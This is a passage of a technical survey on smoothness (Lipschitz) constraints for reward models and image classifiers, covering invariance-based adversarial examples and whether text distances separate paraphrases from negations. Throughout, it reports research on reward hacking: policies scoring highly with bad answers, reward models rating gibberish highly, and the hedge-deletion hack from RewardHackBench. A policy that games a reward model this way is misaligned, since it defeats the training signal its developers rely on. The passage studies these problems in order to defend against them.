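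An early, strong claim for smooth rewards comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's behaviour without being given a reward. In the adversarial version, a classifier learns to tell the agent's actions from the expert's, and the agent earns a reward when the classifier mistakes its actions for the expert's. The off-policy variant also learns from what earlier versions of the agent did, so it needs less new experience. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that on their modest hardware the agent learned nothing unless a gradient penalty kept the learned reward locally Lipschitz.

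Blondé and colleagues focus on the agent's estimates of long-term reward. Each estimate adds up many future rewards, so if the reward can jump between similar situations, the jumps can accumulate until the estimate is useless. They prove limits on this accumulation when the reward, the environment and the policy all vary smoothly.

A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, which the same paper discusses, qualified the result. Methods that explicitly limit the Lipschitz constant were always among the best, but dropout, weight decay and mixup, which limit it at most indirectly, often performed equally well. The setting also differs from that of reward models for language. The agent's situations and actions are lists of real numbers, which have a natural distance, and the classifier keeps learning alongside the agent. Without the penalty, learning failed, which is a different problem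 from a policy that learns to score highly with bad answers.

Kim and Sim tested hacking more directly. They left the reward model unchanged but trained the generator on roughly the lowest score within a small distance of each image. They also nudged the generator's weights in the direction that lowered the score. With one standard training method, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score being optimised from 23.6 to 24.9 while PickScore fell from 20.6 to 20.2, a typical sign of hacking. With the flattened reward, the two scores reached 32.0 and 21.5. Methods that already worked well gained much less. ReFL's PickScore, for example, rose from 21.96 to 22.13.

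The closest counterpart for language models is the gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues, which subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the expected reward. The algorithm estimates the effect of this penalty by moving the weights slightly along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two gradients. This adds about 90 milliseconds to a training step in which generating the responses takes over seven seconds.

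Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they tuned the strength of each method separately for each model size. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preferences and gave the final verdicts. The GSM8K rows use the language-model judge described above.

| Test and policy size | No restraint | Kullback-Leibler penalty | Gradient regularisation |
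|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation performed best in every comparison in one set, with the largest lead where the judge was easy to fool. In a separate comparison of three reward models, its advantage was largest with the weaker ones. With the most accurate one, it did slightly worse than a method that periodically resets the reference policy in the Kullback-Leibler penalty to the current policy.

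These results support the idea that hacked policies tend to be on sharp peaks and that steering away from such peaks helps. They do not show that a smoother reward model would also help, because the reward model never changed. The policy's gradient also shrinks whenever all sampled responses get the same score, for whatever reason. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour maxima that are "flat but incorrect" and could then cause hacking, though they did not observe this. A reward model that scores A and B almost alike would create such a region around B, and the method would not move the policy out of it.

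### Smoothing along a response

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) smooths the score over time, from one reasoning step to the next, so its gains are not evidence about small edits. It uses process reward models, which score a solution after every step. Ordinary training gives each step a fixed label, correct or incorrect. TDRM instead trains each step's score towards a target built partly from the model's own score one or more steps later, while the last step gets the real label. The difference between a score and its target is the temporal-difference error.

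Its mean fell from 0.281 to 0.174, as expected, since the training aims to reduce it. A "local Lipschitz" measure fell from 0.333 to 0.274. Zhang and colleagues calculated this by dividing the change in score between neighbouring steps by $d$, which compares the model's internal states at those steps, and averaging the results over 1,000 solutions. A true Lipschitz constant would be the maximum instead of the average, and $d$ would be a distance. They describe $d$ as cosine similarity, which rises as two states become more alike. TDRM also lowers scores that the ordinary model sets high, so part of the drop may come from a narrower range of scores.

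The gains in best-of-n sampling were small and uneven. On the 500 problems of the MATH-500 test, TDRM picked a correct solution from 1,024 candidates 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary process reward model, a difference of 11 problems. If smoothing protected against over-optimisation, its advantage should grow with the number of candidates. With one step of lookahead in the targets, the advantage grew from 0.8 points with 128 candidates to 2.2 with 1,024, but with two steps it fell from 2.0 points to zero.

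In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combined the smoothed score, weighted at 20%, with a simple check of the final answer. The next table shows average accuracy on five maths tests after training on 2,500 problems.

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary process score | Smoothed score | Answer check | Check and smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
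| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% |
| GLM4-9B | 36.8% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 73.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.1% | 35.1% | 35.4% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5% | 45.6% | 27.5% | 44.9% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.2% | 46.4% | 39.3% | 43.2% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 64.1% | 67.4% |

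Combining the smoothed score with the answer check did best for all eight policies. But the table has no run that combines the check with the ordinary process score, so the gain could come from adding any score for the reasoning, smoothed or not. Training on the process score alone is the setting most open to exploitation, and there smoothing helped three policies, hurt four and made no difference to one. The smoothed score alone also did worse than the answer check alone in seven of eight cases.

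Smoothing over time has its own version of the "not" problem. When a solution takes its first wrong step, the chance of a correct answer drops, and the score ought to drop with it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* proposes a smoothness term that handles this better than its name suggests. For a response whose score after $k$ tokens is $r_k$, it adds to the loss

$$\sum_k \big(r_{k-1}-\mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

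where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the later score as a fixed number. Only the earlier score moves. Its best value is the average of the scores that may follow, so the term makes each score a forecast of the final one.

Suppose that half of the responses beginning "It is" continue as text A, which deserves a score of 3.0, and half as text B, which deserves −1.6. The best score after "It is" is 0.7, the average of the two. The next word, "not" or "safe", shows which text it is, so the score should jump up or down by 2.3. The term doesn't push the scores of A and B closer together. In one example, a model trained this way scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. Its score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed.

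In practice the scores all come from the same network, so smoothing the earlier ones can distort the later ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* acknowledges that tokens with substantial information may force a trade-off between accuracy and smoothness, which can be managed through the weight of the smoothing term. Without smoothing, accuracy on complete responses was 92.6%. With that term alone, it was 92.4% at a weight of 0.1, 91.5% at a weight of 3 and 87.3% at a weight of 10. At a weight of 3, accuracy halfway through a response had risen from 53% to 82%. The test pairs were ordinary preference data, so the figures don't show whether accuracy fell more on pairs where the preference depends on a single word.

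## Adversarial examples caused by too much invariance

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered a similar problem to the deleted "not" several years earlier. Most work on adversarial examples concerns pictures that a classifier gets wrong after a change too small for people to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, teaches the classifier to give the same answer for every picture within a fixed distance of a training picture. This is similar to smoothing a reward model, and it can make the classifier overlook changes that people do notice.

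### Networks that miss what a picture shows

Even networks trained without any such defence are insensitive to many changes in their input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards, from its last layer to the picture. Its answer depends only on a few numbers in that layer, one for each class. They combined these numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

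The network was about as accurate as the standard network ResNet-18. Its error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. A slower search also found such pictures for a conventional network that cannot be run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to the training loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, the loss does not encourage the network to use the others. To test this, they added one pixel to each picture in MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and the pixel's position indicated the correct label. A standard network learned to classify the training digits without error. When the extra pixel was missing, the network misclassified 73.8% of digits, although they were as legible as before.

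Their remedy is to add a second classifier that predicts the label from the unused numbers, and to train the main network to remove information about the label from those numbers. This lowered the reversible network's error in the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

### Two definitions

The 2018 definition of an invariance-based adversarial example put no limit on the size of the change. It counted any input that had a different correct label from the original but produced the same output. If the output is the classifier's final answer, every ordinary mistake counts as an adversarial example. For instance, if a classifier mistakes a 3 for an 8, that 3 counts as an altered version of every 8 it classifies correctly.

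*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) looked for small changes that alter the class, and Tramèr and colleagues made the limit on the size of the change part of the definition. They write $f$ for the classifier and $\mathcal{O}$ for the labelling oracle, which supplies the correct labels and in practice is human judgement. Both of their definitions compare an input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly with a changed version $x^*$.

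| | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer | Changes: $f(x^*) \ne f(x)$ | Stays: $f(x^*) = f(x)$ |
| Correct label | Stays: $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ | Changes to another valid class: $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \ne \mathcal{O}(x)$ |
| Size of change | At most $\varepsilon$ | At most $\varepsilon$ |

In the sensitivity-based case, researchers normally choose a small $\varepsilon$ and assume, without checking, that no change of that size can alter what the picture shows, and therefore its correct label. The two kinds of error conflict where this assumption fails.

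### Why no radius avoids both errors

A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Distance-oracle misalignment means that some input is closer to an input with a different correct label than to one with the same label. The warfarin texts show that a count of edited words is misaligned, because text A, the correct warning, is one word from the dangerous text B and nine words from its paraphrase, text C.

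Simple distances between pictures have the same defect. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph and adjusted the noise until both altered pictures were at the same geometric pixel distance from the original, although people can hardly see the noise.

Misalignment leaves no good choice of radius. Let $x_{\text{other}}$ be the nearest input to $x$ from another class, and let $\varepsilon^*$ be its distance from $x$. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, some input $x_{\text{same}}$ has the same correct label as $x$ but is farther from $x$ than $x_{\text{other}}$ is. Now suppose training makes the classifier give one answer everywhere within a radius $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

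- **If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$,** both $x_{\text{other}}$ and $x_{\text{same}}$ are outside the radius. Training has required nothing of the classifier at $x_{\text{same}}$, so it may give the wrong answer there. That would be an error of oversensitivity.
- **If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*$,** then $x_{\text{other}}$ is inside the radius. The classifier must give it the same answer as $x$, and that answer is wrong.

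An error is possible with a small radius and certain with a large one. For text A, a radius of nine words would protect the paraphrase, but even a radius of one word includes B.

Béthune and colleagues describe a guarantee for Lipschitz networks that creates a radius of this kind. If A's score is above a cut-off by more than the largest change a one-word edit can cause, B's score is above it too.

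Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a fully aligned distance, the obvious fix, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance, one could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

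The same is roughly true of scores. If developers knew the true reward of every answer, they could use the difference in true reward as the distance, and the true reward would then have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But they would no longer need a reward model. Although the lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, a distance that is misaligned less often would still ease the conflict, and the lemma doesn't rule that out.

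### The altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image collection on which researchers had trained strongly robust networks. They measured change either by the number of pixels changed or by the largest change to any one pixel, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

For the pixel-count attack, a program started from a test digit, such as an 8. It slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized the training digits with other labels, then picked the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. Copying all of the differences would have changed more pixels than necessary, so the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried each combination of clusters, and used an image-generating network to pick the most convincing result. These refinements halved the size of the change. The successful digits differed from the originals in 26 of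 784 pixels on average.

The second attack moved every pixel's value towards its value in a digit of another class, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The pixel-count attack succeeded on 55% of digits. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the program succeeded on 21% and the handmade changes on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the handmade changes on 88%. The gap at 0.4 suggests that the program missed most of the possible class changes, so its success rates understate how close the classes are.

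The table compares six networks on two tests. "Resists" is the share of digits that a network still labelled correctly under ordinary attacks, which are meant to change its answer and are assumed to leave the digit recognisable. "Agrees" is the share of successfully altered digits that the network gave the same new label as people did.

| Network | Resists, 25 pixels | Agrees, pixel count | Resists, 0.3 per pixel | Agrees, 0.3 per pixel |
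|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, per-pixel limit | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, geometric distance | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

The undefended network failed every ordinary attack but agreed with people most often on the altered digits. The two networks that best resisted changes of 0.3 agreed with people on none of the digits altered by that amount. These figures come from only 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is seven digits. Lower agreement also did not always come with greater resistance. The network trained with a per-pixel limit gained no resistance to the pixel-count attack, yet it agreed with people much less often on those digits than the undefended network did.

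Cleaner evidence comes from a series of networks that differed only in the radius used in training. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew, and even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The networks resisted ordinary attacks only up to about the training radius. One trained at 0.3 resisted 92% of attacks at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4. The excess invariance extended beyond the training radius, since a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

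Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give a label different from the one in the dataset. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

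People had changed their labels on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a network that always repeated the original label would have scored about the same. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a label that is wrong for many of these digits.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the certified network did well on ordinary test digits, despite being so insensitive, because of how people prepare datasets. MNIST contains centred, straightened digits with clear contrast, and this cleaning creates regularities that do not hold for every digit a person could read. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not spoil it. This feature is overly robust because it predicts the label in the dataset but stays the same under changes that alter the correct label.

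A toy model makes the idea exact. The true class $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+2$ features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1/k)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

The last expression means that each remaining feature follows a normal distribution with mean $z/\sqrt d$ and variance $k$. The oracle uses only the sign of $x_1$. In the world at large, $k$ is big. At $k=100$, $x_2$ matches the true class 50.5% of the time, barely above chance. Cleaning the data brings $k$ down to just above 1, and at $k=1.02$ the match rate rises to 99%. The model also includes a few wrong labels, so $x_1$ doesn't predict the labels perfectly either.

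A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is now about 99% accurate on the cleaned data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the correct label without changing the classifier's answer. The remaining features produce the opposite error. Each predicts the label only weakly. A classifier that adds up many of them can be highly accurate, but tiny changes to all of them at once will flip its answer.

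In preference data, the length of an answer may correspond to $x_2$ and the word "not" to $x_1$. A reward model that relies on length because of a smoothness limit could therefore lose little accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

Data augmentation, which trains on randomly varied copies of each example, can remove misleading features if developers know what they are. In the toy model, randomising everything except $x_1$ leaves only the right feature to learn. For the digits, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each picture before they applied the adversarial change. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network. This may be partly because rotating or shifting a digit does not change how many bright pixels it has.

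*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained models on altered digits with their new labels, much as developers might train a reward model on sentences with and without a "not". Training on both kinds of adversarial example at once gave relatively high robustness to both, and worked better than training on one kind after the other. People had to label the altered digits because the program that altered them often could not identify the resulting digits.

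Collecting human labels during training is expensive. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to do without them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With standard adversarial training, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 of the brightness range cut accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute such losses to conflicting labels. For example, an altered photograph of a frog may begin to look like a deer but still be labeled "frog" in training.

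When a change to a picture might alter its class, their method trains the network towards a blend of its answers for the original picture and for a more heavily altered one. For other changes, it uses a learned measure of visual similarity to keep the altered picture close to the original, and trains the network to give the original answer. The resulting network was more robust than those trained with earlier methods at both radii. The method's weakness is that it relies on the network's own answers, rather than human judgement, to decide when the class has changed.

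### Are the classes far enough apart?

The conflict should not arise if different classes are far apart, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that they are. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any one pixel. In MNIST, the closest training pictures from different classes were 0.737 apart, while attacks in their experiments changed pixels by up to 0.1. In CIFAR-10, the closest were 0.212 apart, and attacks changed pixels by up to 0.031.

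They then proved that a smooth and accurate classifier exists whenever pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class, the classifier divides the distance from the input to the nearest picture of that class by $r$, then chooses the class with the smallest result. Each result has a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, meaning it changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance the input moves. A picture from the dataset gets 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. If it moves by less than $r$, each result changes by less than 1, so its own class still has the smallest.

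This does not contradict the argument about the radius, because separation requires only that classes stay apart, while alignment also requires each class to be compact. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods, not the data, cause the loss of accuracy. One robust method reached 98.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but 84.5% on new ones, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and raised resistance to attacks from 48.6% to 52.3%.

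Yang and colleagues, however, measured distances only between pictures in the datasets. Their separation for MNIST gives a radius $r$ of about 0.37, yet changes of at most 0.3 made people relabel 26% of the handmade digits. The classifier in the theorem would keep the old label on all of these, because the theorem's definition of robustness assumes that nothing within the radius changes class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

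Changes much smaller than the measured separation can also change a photograph's class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255, or 0.031. Their best network got 2,629 of them wrong. By the judgements of three team members and GPT-4, 727 of those no longer fitted the original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The panel was small, and the people knew that the pictures might be altered. Still, their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the same pictures before the attack, so the attack had removed or changed much of what they relied on.

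The objection is even weaker for text. A and B are both ordinary sentences, and they differ by only one word. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier can fit such close pairs without error only if its Lipschitz constant is large near them. A preference dataset without minimal pairs would look well separated, as MNIST does, but only because it leaves out the difficult cases.

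Even real separation might not be enough, because training can fail to find a smooth and accurate classifier that exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there are families of two-class tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple learning method always finds a perfectly accurate classifier, but no learning method averages even 51% accuracy under attack. The tasks are artificial, so the theorem does not show that images or texts behave this way.

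Artificial data also allow an exact test of both errors. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated graphs (sets of linked items) from known probabilities, so they could calculate when a change to an item's links made another class more likely. Every graph network they tested still predicted the old class beyond that point, and this error accounted for a considerable part of the robustness that standard tests measured. They also proved that the best possible classifier avoids both errors. The apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy disappeared once they stopped counting class-changing edits as attacks to resist.

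### Robust networks far from the training pictures

Robust training does not make a network more invariant in every way. Tramèr and colleagues limit their claim to small changes and final answers. They also cite evidence that pictures of different classes with nearly the same internal representations are harder to find in robust networks.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied all the pictures, including meaningless noise, that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer of these dimensions, but even the most robust accepted far more pictures than people would. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025)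 generated varied pictures that a network responded to in the same way. People recognised the pictures from a robust network much better than those from a standard one. Robust training can therefore reduce blind spots far from the data while creating new ones nearby.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to pictures while keeping a network's answer the same. The network still gave the original label with near-total confidence, but a second, independently trained network recognised only 49% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Five people in a pilot also found them hard to recognise. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. Many of these pictures no longer show anything, so they are not invariance-based examples, which must belong to a new valid class. They are more like the gibberish that Bukharin and colleagues found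 that reward models score highly.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures that people could usually classify but on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers. The four networks used to make the pictures each agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50% because each picture set one network against another, but the four rates could have differed much more than they did.

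Seventeen other robust networks are a fairer test, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted ordinary attacks agreed with people no more often than the others did.

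## Distance between texts and difference in meaning

A perfect measure of distance between texts would already contain the answer to the task, but an imperfect one could still make smoothness less harmful. To do so, it would have to put paraphrases close together and texts with reversed meanings far apart. The warfarin texts show how much better it would need to be than a count of edits.

### A limit on the change per character

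The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Text A ("It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin.") is 4 edits from text B, which lacks the "not", and 37 edits from text C ("Taking ibuprofen together with warfarin is dangerous."), which paraphrases text A.

Suppose 98% of judges prefer A to B, so the reward gap between them should be 4 points. A and B are 4 characters apart, so the Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least $4/4=1$ point per character. A and C are 37 characters apart, so with $L=1$ their rewards can differ by up to 37 points. Lowering $L$ to 0.1 still allows a gap of 3.7 points between A and C, and it limits A's lead over B to 0.4 points, a preference of only 60%. To guarantee that C's reward is within half a point of A's, $L$ must be at most $0.5/37$, or about 0.0135.

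| Limit per character | Largest gap between A and B | Highest preference for A over B | Largest gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 37 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 3.7 |
| 0.0135 | 0.05 | 51% | 0.5 |

No row gives both a large gap for the reversal and a small one for the paraphrase. The same reasoning works for any distance $d$. Let $g$ be the gap that A and B need, and $t$ the largest gap that developers will tolerate between A and C. The limit must satisfy

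$$\frac{g}{d(A,B)} \le L \le \frac{t}{d(A,C)}, \qquad\text{which is possible only if}\qquad \frac{d(A,C)}{d(A,B)} \le \frac{t}{g}.$$

With $g=4$ and $t=0.5$, the paraphrase may be at most an eighth as far from A as the reversal is. But it is 9.25 times as far in characters and 9 times as far in words.

Typos cause a similar conflict. "It is no safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin" is one deletion from A and three from B. If A and B are 4 points apart and the limit is exactly 1, this text must score exactly one point below A, although most readers would still read it as a warning. Giving it the same score as A would require $L$ to be at least $4/3$.

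These values of $L$ assume a fixed scale on which one point equals one unit of log-odds. On any other scale, $g$ and $t$ would change by the same factor, so the required ratio would still be one eighth.

The argument also depends on using one limit for every edit. A looser limit around "not" would avoid the conflict, but developers could set it only if they knew which edits matter. Finally, a limit only sets the largest difference allowed between scores. If it is too low, A and B can't be scored as far apart as they should be. Raising it removes the guarantee that A and C score alike, though training on paraphrases might still bring those two scores together without help from the limit.

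### Word vectors

A distance between texts could give less weight to swapping words with similar meanings than to other edits. Word vectors seem suited to this. They are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that tend to appear around it.

Opposites often have similar vectors too. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, included "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". Opposites occur in almost the same contexts, so a method that learns from context has little information to distinguish them. Changing "safe" to "dangerous" could therefore be a small edit when distance is measured with such vectors.

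Mrkšić and colleagues corrected the vectors with 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing dictionaries. Their procedure pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, pulls synonyms together and otherwise keeps each word near its old neighbours where possible. Words meaning "cheap" no longer appeared among the neighbours of "expensive". The rank correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

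Better word vectors still don't solve the warfarin problem. Deleting "not" from A and changing "safe" to "dangerous" gives "It is dangerous to take ibuprofen with warfarin", which means roughly the same as A. Either edit alone reverses the advice, but together they cancel out. A distance that adds up a weight for each edit will usually put this paraphrase further from A than B is, and giving reversals more weight makes that worse.

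### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding represents a whole text as one vector, so it could in principle reflect that two reversals cancel. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed both at the same distance. For example, gte-base gave the negation a similarity of 0.94 to the headline and the paraphrase 0.82.

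The models did better on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When people rated two sentences as almost equivalent, the models put them closer together than a sentence and its negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer 52% of the time.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a case much like the warfarin texts. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness was changed to an instruction to administer it, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. Frias was auditing software meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it raised an alarm only when the similarity was below 0.60. It missed this reversal and all 55 other harmful changes in the test.

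Frias attributes such failures to the way people write. They reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it in mostly new words. In all 180 comparisons of this natural kind, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. When Frias matched the two for how many words they shared with the original, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the change of meaning did affect the embeddings, but in the natural comparisons the change of wording affected them more. The samples were small, with ten pairs per condition. The natural comparison matters more for a smoothness limit, because the limit applies to the texts that policies actually produce.

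Policies also write long answers, in which a single word has less effect on similarity. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants lowered its similarity to the original to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowered it only to 0.98.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested this more systematically by checking whether the embedding of a translation was closer to the English original than to an English version with one change of meaning. Accuracy was about 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs where only one sentence had changed than for single sentences. Explicit negation was the easiest change to detect. Antonyms and swaps of who did what to whom were harder.

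Developers can train embedding models to separate sentences with opposite meanings. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding model called MPNet to move sentences away from their negations. The similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

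The next table applies the ratio from the derivation to these examples. Each cosine $c$ is converted to $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, the straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1. The sentences differ from row to row, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

| Distance | Example | To the reversal | To the paraphrase | Ratio (at most 0.125 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Warfarin | 4 | 37 | 9.3 |
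| Words | Warfarin | 1 | 9 | 9.0 |
| gte-base embedding | Polar bears | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| MPNet embedding | Global warming | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| Retrained MPNet | Global warming | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Embeddings are a large improvement on counting edits, and the retrained model finally puts the paraphrase closer to the original than the reversal. But the ratio of the paraphrase's distance to the reversal's is still four times too high. A limit that allows a 4-point gap for the reversal would also allow the paraphrase to score 2 points too high or too low.

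Retraining also lowered MPNet's average score for finding relevant documents from 43.1 to 35.8. Truong and colleagues also trained the model to place hedged sentences close to their unhedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school" and "I will go to school". This suits a model meant to detect negation, but it could be harmful in a reward model, because removing words such as "likely" from legal answers was the most successful hack in RewardHackBench. If the two versions are close together, limiting how much the score can change between them would make that hack harder to penalise.

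Perhaps no fixed set of vectors can capture sameness of meaning in general. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested pairs of sentences that share most of their words, only some of which are paraphrases. Given one paraphrase pair and one non-paraphrase pair, similarity between standard embeddings identified the paraphrase 55% to 65% of the time (chance is 50%). When language models with at least 1.5 billion parameters processed both sentences together, a simple classifier on their internal states did so 90% to 96% of the time.

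Deng also found that retrained embeddings could reach 87% to 93% on these pairs, but their scores on a different set of question pairs then fell from 81–83% to 69–74%. A model that reads two texts together could therefore supply better distances for selected pairs. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties can't use such distances, because they act on the vectors inside the reward model as it reads one response.

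### What a certificate says about "not"

Despite its faults, edit distance has the advantage of allowing a certificate, which is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every text within a certain number of edits of the original.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives certificates from a Lipschitz constant. Its method, LipsLev, extends the Levenshtein distance to the vectors inside a network. Deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old one and the new one. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants limits how much one edit can reduce the winning class's lead. If the lead is 2.6 and the limit is 1, no two edits can change the answer.

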